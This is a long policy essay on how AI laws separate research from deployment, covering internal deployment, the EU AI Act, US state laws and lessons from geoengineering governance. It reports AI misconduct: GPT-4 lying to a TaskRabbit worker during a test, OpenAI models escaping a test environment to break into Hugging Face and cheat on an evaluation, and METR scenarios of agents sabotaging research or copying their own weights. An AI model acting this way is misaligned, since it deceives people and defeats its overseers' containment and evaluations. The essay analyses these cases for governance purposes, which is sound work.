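# Separating research from deployment in AI capability testing: containment, registration, reporting and staged release

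## Why testing and releasing an AI capability can be the same step

Regulators often separate research from deployment when a technology is risky. Scientists and companies may study and test it under light rules, and stricter ones apply once somebody puts it to use. This is meant to let people learn about a capability without bearing the consequences of its use. It works only if a test changes nothing outside itself and nobody relies on the technology for real work during testing. Both conditions often fail with the most capable AI models.

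*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three assumptions that American and European AI rules have inherited from product law: development and deployment happen at different times, the risks come from external use, and legal obligations start when the product enters the market. These assumptions are sensible for most goods. A carmaker can crash prototypes all year without endangering anyone on the road. The danger starts when customers drive the cars, so the crash tests come before the sale. In some fields, authorities can already watch during the phases when people understand the risks least. American drug companies submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing starts, and nuclear inspectors work on site.

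### Models, tests and agents

The AI models discussed here consist mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers. To train a model, a developer uses a computer to adjust the weights until the model predicts text well, and then to adjust them further until its answers suit the people who rate them. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough computers can run the model, so a thief who copies them gets nearly everything of value. Developers add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring users. They also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research.

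A capability test is one or more runs meant to find out what a model can do. Testers often want the safeguards reduced, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have done the task. While preparing GPT-4, OpenAI gave more than 50 outside experts early versions of the model, including one with minimal safeguards. It described this work in the system card (the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards) that accompanies the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

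On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when someone wraps it in a program that carries out what its text proposes, for instance by running code, searching the web or sending a message, and feeds the result back to the model for the next step. This program can be very simple, but it means that a test can affect systems and people outside the model.

Internal deployment is the use of a model for real work inside the organisation that developed it. Release means giving people outside the organisation access, either through a service that the developer controls or by publishing the weights. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that internal deployment can last a few months before a launch or for the model's whole lifetime, and can range from light office help to agents that run large parts of the company's work.

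### How the steps merge

A test can act on real systems while it runs. Before GPT-4's launch, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside research group, tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers and gather resources without human help. ARC ran the model in a loop that let it execute code and delegate to copies of itself. One task involved a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep automated programs out. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not and that a vision impairment made the images hard to see, and the worker supplied the solution.

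ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own, but a real person had received a false answer before ARC could report anything. Another tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database and a supplier catalogue, and found purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The tester then ordered one of the proposed compounds, which arrived at a home address although the supplier had asked for a university or laboratory one. OpenAI warns that it hand-picked the examples in the system card, so they don't show how often such things happen. They do show why testers use real people and services, since it is hard to learn from a mock-up whether a model can hire a person or buy a chemical.

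In those cases the testers chose to allow contact with the outside world. By 2026 it could also happen against their intentions. According to *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* (IBTimes UK, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that two of its models had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an AI platform, to cheat on an evaluation.

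A model can also do real work inside the company long before anyone outside can use it. GPT-4 is the standard example. In its March 2023 launch post, OpenAI wrote that it had "been using GPT‑4 internally, with great impact" on support, sales, content moderation and programming, but it did not say when this use began. Training had finished in August 2022, so staff could have used the finished model for about seven months at most. Pistillo writes that the model was available internally for six months before its release and cites the system card, but the six months in the card are the time OpenAI spent on safety research, risk assessment and improvement before the launch. Six months of internal availability is plausible, but OpenAI does not state it in either document.

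Unlike a prototype on a test track, a model used inside the company before release may be able to change the developer's production systems, which a customer's chatbot cannot do. Kwon and Casper describe internal models that run with fewer safeguards and wider permissions than customers get, including access to the company's own code and the ability to start training runs. Outsiders also lack the user complaints, independent analysis and press coverage that usually reveal a faulty product. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, write that developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, under limited external oversight. A flaw in such a model could affect its successors before customers have seen any of them.

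The models a company uses can differ widely from those it sells. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an unreleased internal model that outperformed its Claude Mythos 5. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, citing the news site Axios, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. A company can therefore publish a model's results, and affect the outside world through them, without releasing the model.

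Finally, releasing a capability may require no further building. OpenAI released GPT-4 by opening it to paying ChatGPT subscribers and, from a waiting list, to software developers. The model could also handle images, but OpenAI gave that ability to a single partner at first. On 30 September 2026, Google withheld its new model Gemini 4 Argon from the public and gave access to a limited group (*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Digital Journal, 2026). In both cases the capability already existed and the company decided who could use it. To release a model with open weights, the developer publishes a file, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

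A public launch can require work that testing does not. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), lists what is needed: filters that catch dangerous requests, user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud partners, legal work, and extra training for tasks that the company itself does not need. OpenAI did change GPT-4 before launch, and in most cases the later version behaved much more safely. But most of this work goes into safeguards and packaging. OpenAI observed that GPT-4's capabilities seemed to come mainly from the first, large phase of training, and that later training based on human ratings did not improve its exam results. A developer who skipped the extra work would release the model sooner, but the release would be more dangerous.

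Patel expects companies to keep their best models for internal use. He argues that as AI speeds up AI research, a delay of a given number of months will amount to a larger difference in capability, and a company racing to build the next model will gain less from serving customers with the current one. He is predicting from incentives, and commercial pressure could still lead companies to release their best models. If he is right, a rule that applies only at release will leave the most capable models uncovered for longer and longer.

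### METR's case against the public-release checkpoint

In January 2025 METR, a research organisation that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, published *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. METR argued that merely possessing a powerful model, or using it internally, can endanger people who never become customers. It criticised the focus on testing just before public release, which was common in developers' safety policies and in earlier work by outside evaluators, including its own. METR wrote that this would be the right time to test if AI were like a car or a toy, with most of the danger coming from malicious customers or mass adoption.

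METR names three such risks. The first is theft. Criminals or a foreign state could copy the weights of a model that the developer has never released, and testing before release does little to prevent that. A company can end the risks of using a model by withdrawing it from public service or forbidding staff to use it, but the weights remain worth stealing for as long as they exist. METR therefore considers training much less reversible than public or internal deployment.

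The second is internal misuse. Employees might use a powerful model for their own ends, for ideological or practical reasons, and a test after they have started using it comes too late. The third is loss of control, where an agent pursues goals that nobody intended. METR's examples are agents that sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside computers or win over human supporters. This could happen during internal use or even during training, before the scheduled test.

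METR says that testing models before public deployment is probably necessary and can prevent many harms by outsiders, such as cybercrime through a developer's service or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. But it objects to treating an unreleased model as safe. It asks developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, forecast a model's capabilities before training it, secure the weights, monitor internal use, and disclose how they make these decisions. It concedes that disclosure can reduce security somewhat, because thieves may not look for a model they have never heard of.

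METR's argument was about what could happen and cited no incident. A year later, in a pilot assessment that ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is based on that assessment, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the conclusion that the companies' agents plausibly had the "ability and motive" to start running without human knowledge on a small scale. This is still a judgement about what could occur, but it rests on access that outsiders had not had before. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported for Axios that more than two dozen sources saw the gap between AI power and human control widening dangerously fast. Unnamed sources are weak evidence about any particular model.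 However, Anthropic's own spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the company had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to strengthen security, a precaution against theft at the stage where METR wanted one.

METR's first remedy is earlier testing, which has limits by METR's own argument. A finished model can be tested only once its weights exist, and by then they can be stolen, so only forecasting and security can address theft in time. Testing earlier also doesn't contain the test itself. ARC tested GPT-4 well before the launch, and the model still gave the TaskRabbit worker a false answer.

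Patel goes further than METR. He argues that safeguards too weak for the public are far too weak for letting a model build its successor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days of that period. His reasoning is strong for loss of control, because an agent with access to training runs can do more damage than one in a customer's browser. It is weaker for misuse, because a company knows its employees and can watch them, while the public includes strangers who will keep trying until a safeguard fails. A model can reasonably be fit for one group and unfit for the other, so a single checkpoint, wherever the law puts it, will come too late for some risks or needlessly hold back some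 uses.

### The tools of a separation

Regulators and developers therefore have to combine several tools. Line-drawing settles what counts as research or as deployment, and so which duties apply. Containment uses technical and organisational limits to keep a test from affecting anything outside it. Registration means that a developer enters itself, a model or a planned test in an official or shared record, usually before the activity starts. Reporting means telling authorities, affected parties or the public what a test found and what went wrong. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and has to meet conditions before each one. Enforcement covers the checks and penalties that apply when a developer ignores the other measures.

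## Deciding what counts as research and what counts as deployment

Suppose a developer has trained a model but not released it. Its researchers test the model on computers with no outside connection, then repeat the test with live internet access. Its engineers use the model every day to write code, and 50 outside partners try it out. Most people would call the offline test research. The other three uses are harder to classify, but a law that regulates research more lightly than deployment has to classify them to determine the developer's duties.

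### Six criteria and how to get round them

Lawmakers can classify an activity as research or deployment by its purpose, who has access to the model, whether the activity can affect outside systems, its scale and duration, how much anyone relies on the results, or whether its effects can be undone.

A purpose test protects a safety researcher who trains a deceptive model to study deception, whatever the size of the experiment. But an agent can do harm even in well-intentioned research, as GPT-4 did when it deceived the TaskRabbit worker during ARC's test. Developers can also game a purpose test easily, because they write the description of the purpose themselves. Kwon and Casper point out that a company using a model to automate its research gets useful work from it while gathering data to improve it. Its managers could truthfully call all of this testing.

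Access is easier to check because outsiders need accounts, contracts or a copy of the weights, all of which leave traces. A rule based on access covers a trial with an outside partner but nothing the staff do, including using the model to build its successor. Under such a rule, a company could keep the model in-house, sell what it produces, such as software or drug designs, and still count as doing research for years.

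For a capability test, the criterion most directly tied to harm is whether the model can affect people or systems outside the test. This separates a sealed test from one with internet access, but it doesn't cover an engineer who misuses the model inside the company or a thief who copies the weights. It also needs to account for the kind of access, since a model that can only read web pages has much less influence than one that can send messages and submit forms. A developer can get around the criterion by declaring an environment sealed without checking. A test environment can also fail to contain a model, as happened when OpenAI models that had started out inside one broke into Hugging Face.

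Scale and duration have the advantage of being measurable. The European Commission explains that companies may test a high-risk AI system, such as one that filters job applications, in the real world for at most six months, extendable by six more. Kwon and Casper suggest a cap on the computing power a developer may spend on running a model before having to comply with the rules. They expect a cap to be harder to game than a description of purpose, and it would limit how long an unassessed model is exposed to theft. But they concede that it may not match the risk. A single message was enough to deceive the TaskRabbit worker, while a harmless test can run for weeks. A developer could also split a long test into short ones, or restart the count by giving the model a new version number.

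An organisation relies on a model if it would notice the model disappearing tomorrow, as the engineers who code with it every day certainly would. Kwon and Casper list reliance, access to sensitive infrastructure and reduced safeguards among the functional criteria, which depend on what a system does rather than what the company calls it. They consider these criteria well targeted but hard to verify, since regulators would depend on the company's own account. A manager could require a person to sign off on every piece of the model's code, then describe the model as an assistant that nobody relies on. Reliance is also an incomplete test of risk, because a model can escape from a test even if nobody relies on it.

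Reversibility matters most for steps that a developer cannot take back, such as publishing weights or emailing a stranger. In the EU's real-world tests of high-risk systems, the people involved must give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the outcomes. The reversibility requirement is difficult to apply because someone has to predict the outcomes before the test. Switching a model off also doesn't undo the messages it has already sent, though a developer could still argue that everything is reversible because it can switch the model off at any moment.

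None of these criteria sorts all four uses sensibly on its own. European and American lawmakers have relied mainly on purpose and access, with some important additions.

### The EU AI Act and a company's own use

The EU AI Act distinguishes AI models from AI systems. A system combines a model with the parts it needs to take in information and act, such as a chat window or a connection to other software. A general-purpose model is one, like GPT-4, that can perform many different tasks. Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act applies to providers who place systems or general-purpose models on the EU market or put systems into service.

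Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, even if free of charge (Article 3(10)). Putting into service means supplying a system for first use, either to the organisation that will use it or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose" (Article 3(11)).

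In Pistillo's analysis, the Act could apply to a model that never leaves the company in four ways, of which the phrase "own use" is the most direct. The second is a broad reading of "placing on the market" that would include use in the provider's own business, though he doubts that this fits the natural meaning of the words. The third is Article 2(1)(b), which applies to anyone in the EU who uses an AI system under their own authority and could include the staff of a foreign developer's European office. The fourth is Article 2(1)(c), which applies to foreign companies when people in the EU use the output of their systems. It could cover a laboratory that ran an internal research agent in California and sent the findings to colleagues in Europe.

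All four routes require a link to the EU. A company that kept the model, its users and its results in the United States would probably fall outside the Act. This is a serious limit because many frontier developers are American.

The main argument against covering internal use is that, read literally, the text gives a developer no duties for an in-house general-purpose model until the developer offers it to somebody. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting systems into service, but not models. Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market from the definition of a general-purpose model.

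Pistillo answers by citing Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. Under this recital, a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Engineers can do little with a model until it is connected to files and tools, so this would cover most in-house models that do useful work. He adds that the literal reading would oddly make the Act cover internal systems built on weak, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

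The Act's aims support Pistillo's argument better than its wording does. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, a principle Pistillo himself uses to reject a generous reading of Recital 109. An opponent could use it against him by arguing that legislators who wanted to cover models put into service would have said so in Article 2.

Recital 97 also exempts a company from the duties for models when it uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that these are not essential for supplying a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, notes that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs to this category, so an unreleased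 frontier model would normally not qualify for the exception.

The European Commission published its own interpretation in July 2025, in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use counts as placing a model on the market if the process is essential to a product or service for third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The Commission will enforce the Act on this basis, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

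Even on the Commission's reading, "essential" is hard to apply. Schnurr describes a model that starts in a back office and gradually comes to support a service for customers, although nobody outside has access to it. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, was supposed to clarify providers' duties during development, but *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, finds no significant explanation of them in the guidelines.

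### The EU's two research exemptions

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems specifically built and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A general-purpose model that also helps to build customer products doesn't qualify, because science isn't its only purpose. It is less clear what counts as scientific. Recital 25 deals with "product-oriented research" separately, so work on a company's next commercial model probably doesn't qualify, but the Act defines neither "scientific research" nor "product-oriented research".

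Pistillo borrows the distinction between scientific research and product-oriented research from REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as experiments or analysis under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research is scientific work to develop a product or a substance further, and it can run at full production scale. Applied to AI, the distinction would exempt "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave under laboratory conditions, and models built to study how neural networks compute. It would not exempt work on better training methods for commercial models or on more efficient use of chips.

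Pistillo acknowledges weaknesses in the analogy. CERN's Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale. Under the EU's data protection law, scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work, so a company could cite that law to support a much wider exemption. Purpose can also change later, for instance when an AI system discovers a training method in a scientific project and the company uses it for its next product.

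The words "AI systems or AI models" may create a further loophole. If either can qualify without the other, a developer could place an ordinary general-purpose model inside a system built only for science and claim the exemption for the system. Pistillo treats this as an open question.

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. Pistillo takes "service" to include internal service, so on his reading the exemption ends when the engineers start using the model for their work. The European Commission's general guide to the Act describes the exempt work as taking place before a system or model "is released on the market". A developer could cite that wording to argue that a model used only in-house is still exempt.

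Under the last sentence of the article, as printed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Article 60 allows such tests for high-risk systems if the developer submits a plan to the authorities, registers the test and obtains consent. Schnurr finds no such route for general-purpose models, yet developers often test these on outsiders by putting new models on public comparison sites such as LMArena, sending some users of an existing product to an updated version, or giving selected customers a private preview. All the duties for general-purpose models begin at once if this counts as placing on the market, but none do if it counts as exempt testing, so developers have a strong incentive to argue that it is testing.

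### What "deploy" means in American law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use nearly the same language. Kwon and Casper report that both define deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party, and both require developers to publish a transparency report before deploying a new model. California's definition excludes access given primarily so that the third party can develop or evaluate the model.

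Both states set separate duties for internal use. Large frontier developers must describe how they assess the risk of a catastrophe from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight, and must send the authorities confidential summaries of these assessments every quarter. They must also review their assessments when they decide to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

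Neither statute defines "extensively". It could refer to the length or volume of use, to how closely the company has integrated the model into its work, or to how much it relies on the results. Kwon and Casper call this a critical ambiguity because a developer cannot tell when continuing development becomes regulated use. This is a problem for the duty to review, since a company could expand use gradually without ever making a decision that it regards as the start of extensive use. On the wording they quote, though, the duty to describe internal risks and the quarterly summaries apply to internal use of any extent, so they would still cover a company whose use was not considered extensive.

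Kwon and Casper describe the RAISE Act as of January 2026. New York has since finalised its amendments, so any clause a reader relies on is worth checking against the amended text. The Act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York state.

The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, defines developers broadly but deployment narrowly. It covers anyone who develops an advanced AI system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, and these developers would have to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights on request. The bill defines deployment as releasing a system or providing access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Its main sanction is to bar developers who do not comply from deploying their systems.

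Kwon and Casper conclude that the ban gives the government no power over a system that the developer never releases. They also note that this does not fit the bill's aims, because evaluators would have to look for scheming and for ways a model could escape human control, both of which can become dangerous during internal use.

### One unreleased model under four regimes

The table applies these definitions to the developer's four uses of its model. It assumes the model and the company are large enough for each law to apply, some staff and partners are in the EU, and the company operates in both states. "Disputed" means commentators disagree or the wording supports more than one reading. The RAISE column follows the January 2026 wording.

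| Use of the model | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Federal proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Sealed test | Exempt under Article 2(8) | Not deployment; internal-use duties may apply | As in California | Not deployment; government can request code and weights |
| (b) Same test with live internet access | Disputed: may be "testing in real world conditions" | Not deployment; internal-use duties may apply | As in California | Not deployment; same duty to hand over material |
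| (c) Daily coding by staff | Disputed: probably "own use", which would also bring in the model under Recital 97 | Not deployment; internal-use duties apply. Disputed: whether the use is "extensive" | As in California | Not deployment; same duty to hand over material |
| (d) Trial by 50 outside partners | Disputed: probably placing on the market, but developers can call it a test | Deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model | Probably as in California | Probably deployment |

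The entries in the three American columns are the same for the sealed test and the test with internet access. Those definitions are based on access, and no third party receives the model in either test. Yet connecting the model to the internet exposes strangers to it. Under the same definitions, ARC's test of GPT-4 would also have counted as purely internal if OpenAI's own staff had run it.

The EU Act is the only one of the four with definitions that might capture the difference, and they fit the case badly. As Schnurr explains, Article 3(57) defines testing in real-world conditions as temporary testing of an AI system "for its intended purpose", outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and verify that the system conforms to the rules. A developer that wants to know whether its model can break into computers is not testing the model's intended purpose, so it could argue that the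 definition doesn't apply and that Article 2(8) still exempts the test. On that reading, a test of a hacking ability that nobody wants to sell would be easier to exempt than a trial of a useful product. Even if the developer lost the argument, its duties would be unclear, because running a test would not have placed the model on the market.

When engineers use a model for daily coding, the disagreement is mostly about what "own use" means and how much force Recital 97 has, but the facts may also help to decide it. If the engineers use the model to write the software behind the company's public chatbot, the Commission could call that process essential to a service for third parties. If they use it only for experiments that never reach a product, the developer has a better case, at least until the systemic-risk rule removes the internal-process exception.

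The Commission's own examples suggest that the EU AI Act covers the partner trial. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a law firm's summary of the guidelines, lists access through a programming interface and copying a model onto a customer's own infrastructure among the ways to place it on the market. The definition sets no minimum number of customers, and a free trial still counts as supply. Schnurr nevertheless treats private previews as a grey area, because they are often meant to collect feedback before a commercial launch. In California, which has an exception for evaluation, the answer depends on what the partners do with the model. Fifty security firms looking for flaws are probably evaluators, whereas fifty banks using the model for their daily work are probably customers, whatever the contract calls them. Under the federal proposal, the words "providing access" make it hard for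 a developer to argue that a model running on its own servers has never left its custody.

### Models that change after the assessment

The table is written as if the model were fixed, which it may not be. Customers want a product that behaves consistently, so developers release it in versions. Kwon and Casper argue that internal models are under no similar pressure to stay the same. A company can train the model on company code, connect it to more tools, or split it into variants for different departments. There may be no single day when an experiment becomes a deployment, and an initial assessment can soon be out of date.

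In their example, a company assesses a model in January and then adjusts it daily through February, adding tools and giving it new kinds of work. By March the model may be able to do far more than the version the company assessed. If the company considers each adjustment immaterial, it may never have to disclose the total change. The company will mention the model in its next quarterly summary, but the authorities won't see the underlying test results.

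Under all of these laws, the company has a large say in what counts as a material change. SB 53 and RAISE require large developers to write their own criteria for when a modified model needs new disclosures. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the Act, is more specific. Developers who sign it must update their model reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through access to additional tools or more computing power for running the model. But they must reassess their safety case only when they have "reasonable grounds to believe" that it has been materially undermined, and they judge those grounds themselves.

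A numerical threshold would remove some of that discretion. The European Commission uses one for companies that modify another company's general-purpose model. They normally become providers only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. An inspector could check this from records. However, the rule would work poorly for monitoring an in-house agent, because giving the agent a password to the production servers requires no training.

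Schnurr shows that changing one AI system can affect others that nobody has modified. He describes a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to two others, one that advises on anaesthesia and one that monitors patients for complications after the operation. The supplier improves the first system in a way anticipated in its original assessment, so no new assessment is due. The other two now receive scores that differ from those their makers tested them on, and they may perform worse. A developer whose agents call on one another could have the same problem.

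Schnurr's remedy for high-risk systems is a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. He warns about the extra work, but the check would also address the January-to-March problem. Kwon and Casper suggest specific triggers, such as a newly demonstrated ability to deceive or a connection to a high-stakes application, and continuous records of modifications that auditors could inspect. A regulator could combine the two proposals by naming the events that always require a fresh look, including new tools, wider permissions and weaker safeguards, and leaving other small changes to the periodic check. Companies would still decide what to record, but they could no longer treat access to the production servers as a minor change.

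### The burden on research and the risk of relabelling

One objection to covering more of these uses is that it would burden ordinary research. AI researchers test constantly, and many of their tests involve outsiders or the internet. If every such test triggered the full duties of a commercial launch, researchers would run fewer of them, including some that reveal dangers. Schnurr warns that treating all external testing as market placement could impose significant compliance burdens. Companies including Apple and Microsoft gave support or input to the series in which his paper appeared, but he also warns that an overly generous exemption would undermine the Act.

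Kwon and Casper describe the other side of this dilemma, which is that if the law exempts anything a company can describe as research, companies will describe more of their work that way. They have an incentive to do so because a model that speeds up a company's own development is very valuable, and calling it research takes no effort. Schnurr does not estimate the cost of compliance, and Kwon and Casper infer the danger from incentives and the wording of the laws, without documenting a company that relabelled its work.

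The objection about ordinary research is weakest for the American laws. Their internal-use duties apply to large frontier developers, so a broader definition would leave a university group studying a small model largely unaffected. The objection is stronger in the EU, where the Act's scope depends less on company size. Kwon and Casper argue that the extra cost would be modest even for large developers, because they already do similar safety work for the models they sell. But they also say that internal models often have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than public ones. A developer therefore could not simply reuse the public model's assessment and would have to pay for some new work.

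Much of the conflict comes from making too many duties depend on a single line between research and deployment. EU lawmakers drew a narrower line in July 2026, when they amended the AI Act through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Under its recitals, providers may still develop the technical ability to generate images, and the ban applies to them when they place a system on the market or put it into service. For abuse material, the recitals also protect testers who check whether a system complies with the ban, and an exemption for a specific activity like this is harder to extend to other work than one for research in general.

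Lawmakers could take a similar approach to capability tests and attach separate duties to each criterion. If the model had internet access, the company would need safeguards to protect outsiders before the test starts. If staff relied on the model, the company would need security, monitoring and an internal risk assessment. If partners had access, the duties of a release would apply. These duties would depend on what the model can reach and who uses it, so a small sealed experiment would trigger none of them, and a company could not avoid them by renaming its work.

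An AI law could grant the research exemption only to developers who can show that their test is contained. This would resemble the approach in REACH, where European guidance interprets "controlled conditions" to mean that procedures are in place to minimise or control the exposure of people and the environment. Proving containment would take some extra work, but far less than a commercial launch would require, and a developer who couldn't prove it would be running a test that might affect other people.

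## What solar geoengineering and ocean fertilisation show about limits on tests

Exempting contained tests requires some agreement on how large a test's effects can be before it counts as use. Climate scientists and lawyers have argued about this since the late 2000s, because two proposed ways of limiting global warming would alter the atmosphere or the sea. Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by reflecting a little more sunlight back into space. In the version researchers model most often, aircraft would release fine particles into the stratosphere, the layer above most weather. Other proposals would brighten clouds over the ocean. Ocean fertilisation would add a scarce nutrient, usually iron, to the sea so that algae grow and take up carbon dioxide. Some of that carbon sinks when the algae die, but scientists are unsure how much stays down and for how long.

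Deploying solar geoengineering at full scale would affect countries that had never agreed to it. *Reflecting Sunlight* (2021), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, lists damage to the ozone layer, changes to the Indian monsoon, and catastrophically rapid warming if a large programme stopped among the possible risks. A test with a kilogram of particles could cause none of these effects, but people disagree about whether its small size is reason enough to allow it.

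### Principles for research and deployment

In 2009 a group of academics in Britain drew up the Oxford Principles, five short rules for geoengineering. Governments should regulate it as a public good, the public should take part in decisions, researchers should disclose their work and publish the results, independent experts should assess the effects, and nobody should deploy a technique before arrangements for governing it exist. The first four rules apply to both research and deployment, so only the last depends on distinguishing between them.

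McLaren and Corry (2021), in *The politics and governance of research into solar geoengineering*, contrast these rules with five others from a 2010 conference at Asilomar in California, which were written for research and implicitly left deployment aside. The organisers followed the example of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists discussed the safety of genetic engineering. According to McLaren and Corry, an important difference was that the biologists had managed to present public concerns as a purely technical matter of risk, whereas geoengineering kept raising political and ethical questions on which the public did not trust scientists to regulate themselves.

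A scientist could not use any of these principles to decide whether to launch a particular balloon carrying particles. By 2013 several groups had agreed that larger and riskier experiments need more control, but Parson and Keith (2013), in *End the Deadlock on Governance of Geoengineering Research*, complained that nobody had defined the boundary between small and large experiments.

### Parson and Keith's two thresholds

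Parson and Keith proposed two limits based on radiative forcing, the change a project makes to the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. They suggested averaging it over the globe and a full year so that the figure reflects the area, duration and strength of the intervention. Governments would let valuable research proceed below roughly 10⁻⁶ watts per square metre. They would refuse to conduct, fund or allow any project above roughly 10⁻² watts per square metre, and scientists would declare that they had no present scientific reason to attempt one.

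The upper limit is about one three-hundredth of the warming effect of the greenhouse gases that people have added since industrialisation, which trap a little over 3 watts per square metre. A project would reach that limit by dimming sunlight by 1 watt per square metre for a year over about 5 million square kilometres, an area larger than the European Union. It would reach the lower limit by doing the same over about 510 square kilometres, the size of a large city.

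Parson and Keith preferred to regulate experiments by size rather than purpose. A single aircraft flight, a fish farm or a sewage outfall can disturb the environment more than many proposed experiments do, yet nobody calls those geoengineering. A rule that applied only to people who admitted to studying geoengineering would also give researchers a reason to describe their work as something else. Even for small tests, Parson and Keith would require researchers to announce their plans in a registry, publish their results promptly and follow the same environmental and safety rules wherever they worked, so that they could not avoid strict rules by choosing a lenient country.

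The moratorium on large projects was part of a bargain in which scientists would get permission to run small tests and the public would be assured that those tests could not lead to deployment without scrutiny. Parson and Keith did not want a permanent ban, since the world might need the technique, and they left the moratorium's length and conditions to negotiation. To start quickly, they suggested informal talks between agencies that already had some authority. Legal Planet's *Climate engineering* (2013) names the National Science Foundation, the Environmental Protection Agency and the White House science office as candidates in the United States.

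The upper limit is ten thousand times the lower one, and the proposal has no rule for tests between them. Parson and Keith argued that the smallest and largest tests needed attention first and that scientists would learn little from tests of intermediate size. Our World's *Geoengineering*, a commentary that calls for governance before research, objects that they gave no support for this claim and put off the hard questions. The criticism is fair if the proposal is judged as a permanent regime, but as a first step it would have settled the status of the experiments scientists wanted to run, all of which were tiny.

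Averaging over the globe also hides local effects. Dimming sunlight by 100 watts per square metre over 60 square kilometres for a month would stay just under the lower limit, even though people living there would notice. Parson and Keith also require tests to follow ordinary environmental rules, which might catch such a case.

One alternative would limit tests by "controllability" instead of size. McLaren and Corry describe this idea, which Bellamy and colleagues (2017) drew from discussions with members of the public. Controllability covers whether researchers can contain and reverse a test's effects, how uncertain those effects are, and whether people believe the research is free of malign or commercial motives. It is probably closer than size to what worries people about a test, but a regulator would find it much harder to measure.

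### The National Academies' code and permits

In 2021 the National Academies found that no code of conduct for solar geoengineering had been widely adopted and that no government or professional society had formally approved one. They recommended a five-year research programme of $100 million to $200 million, with rules for running it. According to their press release, *New Report Says U.S. Should Cautiously Pursue Solar Geoengineering Research* (Lowry, 2021), the programme should help policymakers understand their options and "should not be designed to advance future deployment".

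Under the recommended code, researchers would protect the scientific quality of their work, minimise its harmful effects and avoid atmospheric experiments with any detectable effect on the climate or environment. They would publish their activities, funding sources and results, deal with conflicts of interest, and accept money only from funders who prioritise cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. They would also have to meet two requirements that have little to do with physical risk: involving the public even when an experiment has no known environmental risk, and promoting racial, gender, geographic and economic equity in the research.

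The National Academies wanted government agencies, universities and charities to enforce the code by making compliance a condition of every grant. This works for scientists who depend on grants, but a company with private investors could ignore the code.

Permits can bind people who have not volunteered to follow any rules. The academies distinguish a general permit, which allows a whole category of activity under fixed conditions, from a specific permit, which each applicant must request. With general permits, a regulator does most of the work once, when writing the conditions, and can then cover many similar projects with little extra effort. Specific permits take more work per project and suit activities whose risks are serious or vary a lot. A regulator can also choose between requiring approval, presuming approval unless somebody objects, and requiring only notice. The academies suggest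 that laboratory work, small studies of atmospheric processes and larger trials could fall under different systems, and that some could be exempt.

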